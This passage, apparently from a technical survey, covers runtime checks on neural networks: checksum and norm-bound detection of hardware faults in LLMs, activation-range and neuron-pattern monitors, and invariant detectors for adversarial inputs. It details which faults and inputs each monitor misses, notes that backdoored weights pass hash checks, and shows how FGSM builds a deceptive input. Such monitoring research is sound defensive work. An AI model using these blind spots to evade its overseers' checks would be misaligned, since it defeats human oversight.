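With whole numbers, the checksum equation holds exactly, so any difference indicates a fault. But many models compute in floating point, which rounds results along the way, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. The two sides of the checksum equation add the same products in different orders, so they disagree slightly even when the hardware has no fault. The monitor therefore needs a tolerance, and it misses any fault whose effect on the checksum is smaller.

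The classical tolerance is proportional to K × u, where K is the number of products in each sum and u measures the coarseness of the rounding. Its derivation assumes that K × u is at most 0.01. For a model with K = 4,096, Ma and colleagues calculated that K × u is about 0.0005 in float32, a 32-bit format, which is within that limit. It is about 4 in float16 and about 32 in bfloat16, the format they used for training. The derivation therefore doesn't justify the tolerance in either 16-bit format, and when they tried it in bfloat16 anyway, it raised false alarms on healthy machines.

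Ma and colleagues also ran the check at float32 on their 15 defective machines. It raised frequent alarms on only one and few or none on the others. This is the only test of checksums on faulty hardware among the studies here, and the result is discouraging but hard to interpret. The machine with frequent alarms had made almost no errors in the closely monitored bfloat16 runs, so the two formats don't seem to trigger the same faults, and nobody counted the errors at float32. Ma and colleagues suggest that the errors may have been too small to detect. They estimate that on one of the worse machines, even if all the wrong values fell in a single row, they would change its sum only about fivefold, which is unlikely to exceed the tolerance. They also suggest that the check may have reduced the load on the chips and therefore the number of errors, or that the errors may have occurred outside the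 matrix multiplications.

Khosla took a more empirical approach and measured the rounding differences. On one model of graphics chip, Khosla ran 20,000 fault-free multiplications of random bfloat16 matrices, compared about 80 million row sums, and fitted a standard statistical model of extreme values to the largest differences. This gave a tolerance at which, by extrapolation, one multiplication in a million should raise a false alarm. Khosla then flipped bits in the finished products, 200 times for each combination of bit type and number of flips:

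| Bits flipped | One flip | Four flips |
|---|---|---|
| Upper half of the exponent | 83% caught | 100% caught |
| Lower half of the exponent | 69% | 98% |
| Sign | 78% | 100% |
| Upper mantissa | 5% | 12% |
| Lowest mantissa bits | 0% | 0% |

For single exponent flips, the average is 76%, below the 90% target Khosla set before collecting any data. The length of the sums did not affect detection, contrary to Khosla's prediction. A seemingly minor design choice, adding all the row sums into a single number before comparing, mattered much more. An earlier version that did this caught none of 1,800 sign and mantissa flips.

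Suppose a check raises a false alarm for one multiplication in a million. A model with 32 layers and seven linear multiplications per layer does 224 of them at each decoding step, so the check would raise a false alarm about once every 4,500 steps. That rate is tolerable if the server responds by repeating one multiplication, but not if it takes the machine out of service.

Khosla's tolerance applies to one chip and one kind of matrix, whereas V-ABFT, a method from Gao and colleagues, computes a tolerance for each multiplication from the spread of the numbers in it. Instead of calculating the variance in full, V-ABFT uses an upper limit on it, (maximum − mean) × (mean − minimum). For the numbers 0, 1 and 5, the mean is 2, the limit is 3 × 2 = 6, and the true variance is about 4.7. V-ABFT's tolerances in bfloat16 were 48 to 158 times the actual rounding error, which is loose but tighter than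 those of an earlier method, A-ABFT, which were 160 to 4,200 times too large. In tests, V-ABFT raised no false alarms and caught every flip in the top five exponent bits of bfloat16, the five that did measurable harm in the previous section's training experiments. It slowed multiplication on Ascend chips by 11.98% on average.

Gao and colleagues also found a way to make the check about a thousand times finer. Many chips read numbers in a 16-bit format but add up the products in 32 bits and round only the final result. A monitor that compares the sums before this rounding can use a much smaller tolerance, but engineers have to build it into the multiplication routine because the 32-bit values never leave that routine.

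### A bound in place of an equation

A cheaper check doesn't test whether the result is right, only whether it is possible. Each entry of C is the inner product of a row a of A and a column b of B, that is, the sum of their products entry by entry. Write |a| for the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A squared length can't be negative, so

0 ≤ | |b|a − |a|b |² = 2|a|²|b|² − 2|a||b|(a·b)

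Dividing by 2|a||b| gives a·b ≤ |a||b|. Repeating the argument with −b gives a·b ≥ −|a||b|. Together, these bounds are the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. To save storage, a monitor can use a single bound for the whole matrix, the length of the longest row of A times the length of the longest column of B.

In the example, the longest row is (3, 4), with length 5, and the longest column is (6, 8), with length 10, so no entry of C can exceed 5 × 10 = 50. A fault that changes 50 to 58 breaks this bound. A fault that changes 19 to 27 stays within it, but the checksum catches the error because the first column then sums to 70 instead of 62. A separate bound for each entry would also catch this fault, since the bound for that entry is √5 × √74, or about 19.2. However, the monitor would then need as many bounds as there are entries.

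| Fault | Single bound | Bound per entry | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 becomes 58 | caught | caught | caught |
| 19 becomes 27 | missed | caught | caught |
| 50 becomes 0 | missed | missed | caught |
| 19 becomes 27 and 43 becomes 35 | missed | caught | missed |

The bound is usually much looser than in this example. The inequality is tight only when the row and the column point in the same direction, as (3, 4) and (6, 8) do. Random vectors with 4,096 entries are nearly at right angles, and their inner product is typically about 1/64 of the bound, so a typical value would have to grow about 64-fold before the monitor reacted. A value that shrinks never breaks the bound. But changing the top exponent bit of a bfloat16 value from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2^128, which even a very loose bound catches.

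### The bound and the checksum in running models

In *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (October 2026), Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues compared the single bound with V-ABFT on five models. Four were dense models, in which every weight takes part in processing every token: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Falcon3-7B and Llama3-8B. The fifth, Mixtral-8x7B, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has several alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to score the experts and choose among them. The researchers protected only the router in Mixtral.

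Altenbernd and colleagues used 1,000 mathematics problems from GSM8K and 1,000 reading questions from SQuAD v2 as prompts. In each run, they randomly picked a protected layer and a 64-by-64 block of activations in its output. They flipped the same randomly chosen bit in 1, 2, 64 or 256 of these activations, either while the model read the prompt or at a random step of its answer. This gave 8,000 runs for each combination of model, dataset and method. They counted any difference from the text of a fault-free run as corruption, even if the answer was still correct.

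Most faults left the text unchanged. In the dense models the bound kept on average 99% of the checksum's detection capability, and neither method raised an alarm in any fault-free run. The 99% is relative to the checksum, not to all harmful faults, and both methods missed some faults that changed the text, including flips in the lowest mantissa bits. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the two performed alike because V-ABFT's tolerance is also loose in these layers. That fits the 48- to 158-fold margin Gao and colleagues measured, and it means the similar performance reflects the checksum's weakness as much as the bound's strength.

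For the router, the bound had only 55% of the checksum's detection capability. Both methods caught most flips in the highest exponent bits, but the checksum also caught a fair number in the lower exponent bits and the mantissa, where the bound caught few. Small errors matter more here because the router ranks the experts by score, so a slight change can send a token to a different expert. The gap is probably because Mixtral's router has only eight output columns. V-ABFT's tolerance shrinks when there are fewer numbers to add, whereas the bound depends only on the longest row and column. Altenbernd and colleagues did not test routers with more experts, or the experts themselves.

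They also repeated the dense-model runs without the KV cache, so that the model recomputed all keys and values at every step. Fewer faults then changed the text, because none could persist in the cache, and the two methods still performed about equally. Once a wrong key is cached, every later multiplication that uses it is a correct calculation with a wrong input, so both checks pass. Turning off the cache is hardly practical, as it makes long answers far slower. A hash or checksum over the stored keys and values would catch later changes to them, but not a value that was already wrong when the server stored it.

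To measure the added running time, Altenbernd and colleagues built both checks into the multiplication routines of three Qwen2.5 models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. The checksum added about 6–13%. The bound added less than 5%, and close to nothing for the two larger models. On average, it reduced the checking overhead by 87%. These figures exclude the time needed to compute the tolerance or the bound, which they measured separately. Computing the bound took about a third of the time that V-ABFT needed, or 4–15% of it if the server computed the lengths of the weight columns in advance. At the largest batch size, 64 requests at once, the checksum added hardly more time than the bound. Large commercial services process many requests together, so they may save less time by switching from the checksum to the bound than the averages suggest.

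The overhead is far higher than the tenth of a percent estimated by counting operations. One reason, according to Huang and colleagues, is that a chip generating text waits more for data than for arithmetic, and a checksum needs extra reads from memory. They add that putting checksums into every low-level routine for every model design would take a lot of manual work. They suggest protecting only selected layers instead, which they estimate recovers most of the lost accuracy with a fraction of the overhead of full protection. They made this estimate by counting operations, so the extra memory reads may make the overhead higher in practice. Altenbernd and colleagues also argue for partial protection, because a defective chip usually makes more than one error and checking a few layers may be enough to find it. Some of the chip's wrong answers would still get through before it was found.

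### Attention is harder to check

Altenbernd and colleagues left out the multiplications inside attention. Modern servers compute attention with fused routines such as FlashAttention, which combine the query–key products, the softmax and the weighted sum of the values in one pass. These routines never store the intermediate matrices, so a monitor outside them cannot sum the matrices' entries.

The solution is to build the check into the routine. *FT-Transformer* (2025) uses checksums for the multiplications and range limits for other steps. For inputs of 16,000 tokens, the checksums added an average overhead of 10.5%, and the range limits added 14.3%, compared with 62.5% for doing the same work twice. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) describes checksums for attention on specialised chips. Its fault tests assume that other error detection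 already protects the memory holding the queries, keys and values, so they don't address a corrupted KV cache. The tests also count a bit flip that produces NaN as undetected, though a separate NaN check could catch it.

The gap matters because attention errors can be harmful but hard to notice. When Xia and colleagues injected faults during training, errors in the values and the feed-forward blocks caused large jumps in the loss that soon faded. Errors in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but did the most lasting damage. Softmax compresses these errors, so they have little visible effect downstream, but the model still attends to the wrong tokens and learns from the result.

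### Checking how activations grow during training

TrainSDC, the system Xia and colleagues built in response, computes the queries and keys twice, as described above, and watches the rest of the forward pass through the residual stream. For each block, it measures how much the stream grows:

growth = log(RMS after) − log(RMS before)

The root mean square (RMS) measures the typical size of the numbers in the stream. The model's rescaling step already computes most of what is needed to calculate it. During training, several chips hold identical weights and process different texts, so the RMS should grow by a similar proportion on each. TrainSDC compares the growth on each chip with the median growth on the others. For example, if the RMS rises from 2 to 2.2 on five chips but from 2 to 3 on the sixth, the sixth ends up 36% above the rest.

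TrainSDC raises an alarm when a deviation exceeds 2.5 times the largest seen in fault-free steps, including recent ones. The minimum threshold was a deviation of 21–34% in the first layer, where normal variation is wide, and 0.7–3.3% in the later layers. After an alarm, TrainSDC discards the step and repeats it before changing any weights. The check is statistical because the growth is not mathematically required to be similar on all chips, but the other chips provide an up-to-date reference that a fixed range limit lacks.

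Xia and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, flipping four bits in each corrupted value. The table gives the recall in the forward pass for the growth check and the repeated query–key computation together:

| Values corrupted per fault | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.4% | 40.9% |
| 1,000 | 83.9% | 69.2% |
| 100,000 | 86.4% | 78.4% |

Recomputation caught every fault in the queries and keys. In a smaller test outside the query–key path, the growth check alone caught 35.4% of faults affecting ten values on Llama and 14.6% on Qwen. For faults affecting 100,000 values, it caught 85.4% and 66.7%. More than a quarter of all missed faults were in the attention scores, before or after softmax.

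TrainSDC raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free training steps, a false positive rate of 0.061%. Because this estimate is based on a single alarm, the true rate could be several times higher or lower. The whole system slowed training by 1.65% on Llama and 6.76% on Qwen.

The finished models were much better than the recall figures would suggest. With ten-value faults, they were practically as good as models trained without any. Most of this improvement came from gradient scaling, which limits the damage from faults without detecting them. TrainSDC multiplies the gradients by 2^15 during the backward pass, which computes them, and later divides them by the same number. Larger numbers already have more of their high exponent bits set to 1, so a flip is more likely to shrink a gradient than to blow it up. Xia and colleagues measured the damage by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when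 a model predicts text less well. On Llama, small faults raised perplexity by 4.04 without protection, by 3.37 with the growth check alone, and by only 0.07 with gradient scaling alone. With 100,000-value faults, scaling alone ended in infinite values, so the checks became necessary. The complete system kept the rise to 0.17.

### Correct arithmetic and unwanted answers

None of these checks can detect an unwanted thought if the model computes it correctly. The checksum equation and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound hold for all matrices A and B, whatever the numbers in them represent. For the same reason, the checks miss many software faults, such as the Gemma 3 bug.

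A hash depends on the particular weights, but a match only shows that they haven't changed since the operator recorded the hash. If they already contained a backdoor, they will pass every time. Range limits and growth checks depend on how a particular network normally behaves, so an unwanted answer could in principle set them off. The studies above didn't test for that, and there is no obvious reason why a poison recipe should need larger activations than a cake recipe. To tell the two recipes apart, a monitor needs a property that holds in one correct computation and fails in another, and finding such a property requires observing the network.

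## Can invariants be learned from a network's normal behaviour?

Since 2018, several research groups have used Daikon's approach to build anomaly detectors for neural networks, mostly for image classifiers and often with self-driving cars in mind. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) explains why the method is attractive there. While a car is driving, the monitor has no way to check whether a pedestrian is really on the road. It can only compare the network's answer with other sensors, the laws of physics or earlier frames, or examine how the network arrived at it.

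### Recording which neurons are on

The simplest record of a network's activity is whether each neuron is on or off. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) build their monitor after training. They run the training images through the network again and record a layer close to the output, where neurons tend to respond to larger features of an image. For each image the network classifies correctly, they write 1 for every neuron above zero and 0 for every other neuron, and add this pattern to a set for the image's class. When the network later classifies a new image as, say, a stop sign, the monitor checks whether the image's pattern is in the stop-sign set.

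Requiring an exact match would raise too many alarms, so the monitor allows a chosen Hamming distance, which is the number of positions in which two patterns differ. Suppose the layer has four neurons and the training images of stop signs produced only the patterns 1100 and 1110. A new image with the pattern 1111 differs from 1110 in one position, while an image with the pattern 0011 differs from the nearest one, 1110, in three. With an allowed distance of 0, both images raise an alarm. With a distance of 1, the monitor accepts 1111 and still rejects 0011. Of the 16 possible patterns, it accepts 2 at distance 0, 8 at distance 1 and 14 at distance 2. At distance 3 it accepts all 16, so it never raises an alarm.

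A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns, so a list of the accepted ones can become very long. Cheng and colleagues store the set as a binary decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one neuron at a time. In the example, the flowchart accepts a pattern if neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 4 is off. It skips neuron 3 because both values occur. A lookup takes at most one test per neuron, however many patterns the set contains. To allow a distance of 1, the software makes one copy of the set per neuron, ignores that neuron's value in the copy, and merges the copies. The diagrams can still grow too large to build, and the practical limit is around 200 neurons. For wider layers, the monitor checks only the neurons that most influence the answer.

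Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with a network whose last hidden layer has 40 neurons. The network misread 1.19% of the validation images, or 119 in 10,000. Converted to counts per 10,000 images, their results are:

| Allowed distance | Alarms | Alarms on misread images | Misread images without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 37 |
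| 1 | 201 | 44 | 75 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 100 |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise the last row, where almost a third of the alarms concern real errors. An image that raises an alarm there is about 27 times as likely to be misread as an average image, which is a good result. But recall in that row is only 16%, because the other 100 misread digits had patterns that matched, or nearly matched, those of correctly classified training images. At distance 0, recall rises to 69%, but about nine in ten alarms concern digits that the network read correctly. So the network usually reads a digit correctly even when its pattern is unfamiliar, and the looser settings miss most errors.

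They also built a monitor for stop signs in a network that recognises German traffic signs. The monitor used a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer. As they raised the allowed distance from 0 to 3, the share of images that triggered an alarm fell from 32.92% to 4.58%, and the share of alarms where the network had made an error rose from 10.13% to 54.54%.

In their view, such a monitor should be easier to certify than a statistical one because its alarms are always genuine. The alarms are genuine only in the sense that each one proves no correctly classified training image of the same class came within the chosen distance. An alarm does not show whether the network's answer is right.

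### Recording the range of each neuron

On/off patterns ignore the size of an activation, so the input (300, 100) in the first section produced the same pattern as (3, 1). Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, instead record the smallest and largest value of each neuron for each class. These limits form a rectangle for two neurons and a higher-dimensional "box" for more. The monitor raises an alarm if any neuron is outside its limits for the predicted class. For each neuron, it needs only two stored numbers per class and two comparisons.

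One box per class often includes a lot of empty space. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with two neurons and five recorded points: (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0), (0.1, 0.5), (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). A single box around these points runs from 0.1 to 1.0 for the first neuron and from 0.2 to 1.0 for the second. It accepts a new point at (0.6, 0.8), although none of the recorded points is close.

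Henzinger and colleagues therefore group nearby points into clusters and draw a box around each cluster. Here the first three points form one cluster and the last two another:

| Box | First neuron | Second neuron | Is (0.6, 0.8) inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five points | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.0 | yes |
| First three points | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.5 to 1.0 | no |
| Last two points | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.3 | no |

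The two small boxes reject the new point and together have only an eighth of the large box's area. In a layer with many neurons, nobody can see how much of a box is empty, so Wu and colleagues introduced a measure called clustering coverage. They divide the large box into a grid, with as many divisions in each direction as there are points, and estimate how many cells the small boxes touch. In the example, the small boxes touch 7 of 25 cells, or 28%.

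Smaller boxes reject more unfamiliar inputs, but they also raise more false alarms, and a short calculation gives an idea of how many. Suppose that n recorded images and one new image all come from the same source. Each of the n + 1 images is equally likely to have the highest value for a given neuron, so the new one sets a record high with probability 1/(n + 1), and a record low with the same probability. If the monitor watches d neurons, the average number outside their limits is then at most

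2d / (n + 1)

MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit. With 40 neurons and one box per digit, an average of about 0.013 neurons per normal image fall outside the box, so at most about 1.3% of normal images raise an alarm. If the software splits the 6,000 images into 77 clusters of about 78 images, the average for each box rises to roughly one neuron per normal image. A monitor with such small boxes would reject a large share of normal inputs unless it had some slack.

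In a test with five digits that the network was trained to recognise and five that it wasn't, Henzinger and colleagues removed all false alarms by enlarging each box by 9%, but the monitor then missed more of the unknown digits. Adding the test images of the known classes to the monitor's record also removed the false alarms, and the detection of unknown classes often barely changed.

Boxes are also fast. On a laptop, the monitor checked 10,000 digits in about 2 seconds while watching four layers. The binary decision diagram took 17 seconds for one layer, and building it for a layer of 84 neurons used up the laptop's 8 gigabytes of memory before it was finished. The published building times, 8 seconds for the boxes and 48 for the diagram, exclude the clustering, which took another 159 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues also tried "octagons", which add limits on pairs of neurons. These took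 121 seconds to run and performed worse on one layer than boxes did on four.

Wu and colleagues added a second set of boxes, drawn around the activations of misclassified training images. If a new input lies in both sets, the monitor outputs "uncertain" rather than "accept". They built 480 monitors for a digit network, one for each combination of ten digits, four layers and twelve clustering settings, and tested them on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. Building the monitors took 2,473 seconds and testing took 85 seconds. False alarms were rare, but many monitors accepted a lot of the clothing pictures as digits until Wu and colleagues made the clusters much smaller. They also found no rule for choosing which layer to monitor. The output layer worked best for digits, but the fourth layer from the end usually worked best for a network trained on clothing.

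### Counting unusual neurons

A box monitor raises an alarm even if only one neuron is slightly out of range. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues use a less strict rule in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*. For each neuron and class, they calculate the mean and standard deviation of the recorded activations. If the values follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about 95% of them lie within two standard deviations of the mean. For each input, the monitor counts the neurons within this range and raises an alarm if there are too few.

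The vote is necessary because, in a layer with many neurons, some will often have unusual values. In a layer of 40, an average of two would be out of range for a normal image. If the neurons were independent, only about 13% of normal images would have all 40 in range, but more than 98% would have at most five out of range. Real neurons are not independent, so Hashemi and colleagues set the threshold from data.

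On MNIST, with some digits left out of training, the monitor's detection rate depended heavily on the layer:

| Layers watched (of eight) | Unknown digits detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.6% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 5.3% |
| 8 | 73.5% | 6.4% |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 79.5% | 7.5% |
| 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 80.0% | 9.8% |

Hashemi and colleagues then adjusted their thresholds to match the box monitor's false alarm rate on four sets of images. Here, the false alarm rate is the share of alarms that are false, not the false positive rate. Their method usually detected at least as many unknown inputs as the box monitor, with a clear advantage on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They acknowledge that both methods sometimes have detection rates too low, or false alarm rates too high, for industrial use.

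In a 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues criticise the Gaussian assumption as arbitrary and recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees for every distribution that at least 1 − 1/k² of the values lie within k standard deviations of the mean. This bound is safer but much weaker. Three standard deviations include 99.7% of a Gaussian distribution, but guaranteeing that share for every distribution requires limits about 18 standard deviations from the mean. A monitor with limits that wide would detect almost nothing. In practice, setting the threshold from data matters more than the shape of the distribution, because a threshold that works on held-out images works whether or not the neurons' values are Gaussian.

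Checking each neuron separately can also miss abnormal combinations of values. If two neurons always rise and fall together, a state in which one is high and the other low can be within both ranges even though it has never occurred. Clustered boxes reduce this problem, and distance-based anomaly scores address it by taking correlations into account.

### Widening the region, with a proof

Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, reports that when such monitors were used on a laboratory race track instead of standard image collections, small changes in daylight set off false alarms, at rates of up to about 1%. Cheng's solution is to record, for each training image, every state that a slightly different image could have produced.

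For example, the training input (3, 1) gives the hidden neurons of the small network from the first section the values 2, 0 and 2.5. If each input can vary by up to 0.1, the first input lies between 2.9 and 3.1 and the second between 0.9 and 1.1. The first neuron subtracts the second input from the first, so its value lies between 2.9 − 1.1 = 1.8 and 3.1 − 0.9 = 2.2. The second neuron stays at 0, and the third lies between 2.35 and 2.65. The monitor stores these ranges instead of the three single values. An on/off monitor can use the same ranges, accepting both "on" and "off" for any neuron whose range includes values on both sides of zero.

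Cheng proves that the monitor will not raise an alarm if every value of a new input is within the chosen margin of the corresponding value of some training input. The proof does not cover inputs further away, and it does not show that the network's answer is right. If someone alters a training image by less than the margin and the network gives a wrong answer, the monitor is guaranteed not to raise an alarm.

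On the race track, the false positive rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the detection of darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed roughly the same. For a camera taking ten pictures per second, that means one false alarm every 80 seconds instead of every 16, if the alarms are evenly spread. This is still far too many for a car that brakes at each alarm. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly raised any alarms.

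The stored region tends to become too large in deep networks, because the calculation treats neurons as independent when they share the same inputs. In the small network, output A is twice the first neuron plus the third. The ranges above give 5.95 to 7.05 for A, but the true range is 6.15 to 6.85. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) gives a similar example, where a neuron's exact range is 0.2 to 1.4 but the calculated range is 0.2 to 1.7. Each further layer can add to the excess. Cheng's method can avoid some of it by applying the margin at a hidden layer instead of the input, but the guarantee then covers inputs with similar activations rather than similar images. Computing time is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) evaluates a program for calculating such ranges on 44 networks, the largest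 with 13.6 million neurons.

Stored ranges can also support a proof about the output. In the example, output B is at most 3.5 and A is at least 5.95, so the answer is A for every state within the ranges. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes how engineers could prove before deployment that no state inside the box leads to a dangerous output, then use the monitor to check that each state is inside the box. The proof only has to cover the layers after the box, which makes it much easier than one that starts from the pixels. In principle, this is the best use of a box monitor, because passing the check then rules out a dangerous output. But engineers have to define "dangerous" in terms of the network's outputs, which is difficult if the danger is a pedestrian the network has failed to detect.

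### Rules that predict the answer

In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) look for patterns that determine the network's answer. Their layer properties have the form "if these neurons in this layer are on and those are off, the answer is A". The later tool Prophecy learns rules of the same form. To find these properties, they record the on/off pattern and the answer for many inputs and train a decision tree, a flowchart that predicts the answer by checking one neuron at a time. Each path through the tree is a candidate rule. A program called Reluplex then tries to prove that the rule holds for every possible input, and can find a counterexample if it doesn't.

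In the small network, the pattern "on, off, on" can lead to either answer, so the plausible rule that it always leads to A is false. The input (3, 1) produces this pattern and the answer A. The input (3, 2.5) gives hidden neuron values of 0.5, 0 and 4, which is the same pattern, but B wins by 7.5 to 5. The pattern "on, off, off" does always lead to A, because only the first neuron is active, which makes A's score twice a positive number and B's score negative.

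Gopinath and colleagues applied the method to a network for ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid a collision. The network has six hidden layers with 50 neurons each. They learned 25 candidate rules from 384,221 inputs in four and a half minutes. One rule, for the answer "clear of conflict", matched 109,417 inputs. Reluplex could not prove the original rule, but after two rounds of tightening, it proved a stricter version within five minutes. The stricter rule fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons for use in a later proof, so it probably matches far fewer inputs than the original.

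These rules helped with other proofs. Reluplex had failed to settle one safety property of the network in 12 hours. Gopinath and colleagues used such a rule to split the problem into parts, which they ran in parallel, and the longest part took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

The rules can also save computation, which is unusual for a check. If an early layer matches a reliable rule, the system can give its answer without running the remaining layers. On a larger digit-recognition network, using rules that were at least 98% accurate on validation images cut the running time by 22%. Accuracy fell from 99.43% to 99.03%, which raised the number of errors per 10,000 images from 57 to 97.

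A network can follow a proven rule and still give a wrong answer. Gopinath and colleagues extracted the decision pattern for a handwritten 1 that the network misclassified as a 2, and calculated a range for each pixel within which the network makes the same mistake. A monitor that looked only for proven patterns would accept every image within these ranges, because the proof covers the network's output and not whether it matches what the person wrote. The invariants in NIC, a detector of deceptive inputs, describe a set of harmless inputs rather than the network itself.

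### Tests on larger networks

The studies above used small networks, and most date from 2018 to 2021. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) tested an improved box monitor on much larger networks. It replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score, which can be the number of values outside the limits of the best-fitting box. In the two-neuron example, the point (0.6, 0.8) has one value out of range for either small box, so its score is 1. Another score adds up the distances to the limits, which gives 0.4 for the nearer box. The monitor can also average the scores over all classes, weighted by the probability the network gives to each. A score works better with small boxes, because a few values out of range don't have to raise an alarm.

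The most demanding test used ImageNet-1K, which has photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, and ResNet-50, a network with 2.94 million neurons. Some of the unfamiliar images, such as pictures of textures, were very different from the training data ("far"), and others showed new kinds of object that resemble the known ones ("near"). The table compares the averaged count of values out of range with two methods that don't use boxes. One treats a high maximum softmax probability as a sign that an image is familiar, and the other, SCALE, adjusts the activations before computing a score. The AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. The false positive rates are for a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar images.

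| Method | Far: AUROC | Far: false positives | Near: AUROC | Near: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 95.1% | 22.4% | 78.6% | 66.2% |
| Highest softmax probability | 85.2% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 65.7% |
| SCALE | 96.5% | 16.5% | 81.4% | 59.8% |

The boxes are far better than the softmax probability at detecting very different images, but almost no better at detecting similar ones, and the network already computes the softmax probability with every answer. Even when the images are very different, an operator who wants to catch 95% of them must accept false alarms on more than a fifth of the normal images.

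The boxes did better on two image transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. For similar images, the boxes' AUROC was 82.3% on ViT-B/16 and 83.0% on Swin-T, higher than any other method's in the comparison, which did not include SCALE. For very different images, it was 92.0% and 93.0%, close to the best.

Yahiaoui and colleagues also tested which layers to monitor. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 kinds of object, adding four earlier layers to the last hidden one raised the AUROC for very different images from 83.5% to 89.9%, but lowered it for similar images from 79.6% to 76.2%. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which a new kind of animal shares with a familiar one.

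This kind of benchmark overstates how well unfamiliarity indicates error. If an image shows an object outside the 1,000 classes, every answer the network can give is wrong, so flagging the image also flags an error. The scores don't show how many mistakes on familiar objects the monitor misses, and the on/off monitor missed most such mistakes on handwritten digits.

The problem of scale would be much worse for language models. Gaperon has 131,072 residual-stream values per token. By the formula above, a box built from a million tokens would leave an average of about 0.26 of these values out of range per token in normal use, or around 260 in a text of 1,000 tokens. A monitor would have to count violations, as the newer methods do, or watch far fewer values. It also couldn't use the separate sets for each class that make the image monitors precise, because a language model's answer doesn't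 belong to one of ten or a thousand classes. A single region for all normal text would have to cover everything from recipes to computer code, so it would probably also include many unwanted answers.

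## Can invariants expose an input built to deceive the network?

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make a network give a wrong answer, often so slightly that a person would not notice. The small network from the first section answers A for the input (3, 1), by 6.5 to 3. Near that input, A's lead over B is 2.5 times the first number minus 4 times the second. An attacker who wants the answer B would therefore lower the first number and raise the second. Changing each by 0.55, to (2.45, 1.55), makes B win by 4.65 to 4.575.

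That is a big change to two numbers, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and tiny changes to all of them add up. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates which direction of change in each number makes the right answer less likely, then moves every number by the same small amount in that direction.

In the example, the hidden neurons' values change from 2, 0 and 2.5 to 0.9, 0 and 2.775. A monitor that records only whether each neuron is on or off would not detect this change, but one that records the values might.

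### Two kinds of invariant

Ma, Liu and colleagues, in *NIC* (2019), brought the term "invariant checking" to neural networks. Their detector, NIC, looks for two kinds of irregularity. A value invariant describes the normal activations of one layer. A provenance invariant describes how activity in one layer normally leads to activity in the next. Ma and colleagues illustrate the difference with two layers of four neurons in a network that reads digits:

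| Input | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal 1 | 20, 30, 0, 0 | 40, 20, 0, 0 |
| Normal 0 | 0, 30, 40, 0 | 30, 60, 50, 0 |
| Altered 1, all neurons weakly on | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 11, 9, 10 |
| Altered 1, layers disagree | 22, 34, 0, 0 | 28, 54, 46, 0 |

When all neurons are weakly on, neither layer resembles anything normal, so a value invariant is enough to expose the attack. In the last row, the first layer looks like a normal 1 and the second like a normal 0, so each layer passes a value invariant on its own, and only the step from the first layer to the second is abnormal.

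To fit a value invariant, Ma and colleagues run harmless training images through the network, record one layer's activations and train a one-class support vector machine on them. This classifier learns a boundary around one kind of data without seeing any other kind. NIC's version scores a new point by its similarity to recorded points, and the similarity falls with distance, so the boundary can curve around separate clusters. It can also exclude abnormal combinations of values, which a single box around the data cannot. In 15 tests on one digit network, the curved boundary caught every adversarial image, while a straight one caught between 8% and 45% in all but one test.

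Provenance is harder to fit because recording two layers together produces too many numbers. One of the networks had a layer with 802,816 neurons. Ma and colleagues instead freeze the network and attach a probe to each layer, which is a new softmax layer trained to predict the image's class from that layer's activations. This reduces each layer to one probability per class, so two neighbouring layers of a network that classifies digits yield only 20 numbers. NIC then fits a one-class support vector machine to these numbers.

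The early probes don't have to be right. One may classify a bird as a bat because both have wings. The invariant then records "bat, then bird" as normal, but not "dog, then bird".

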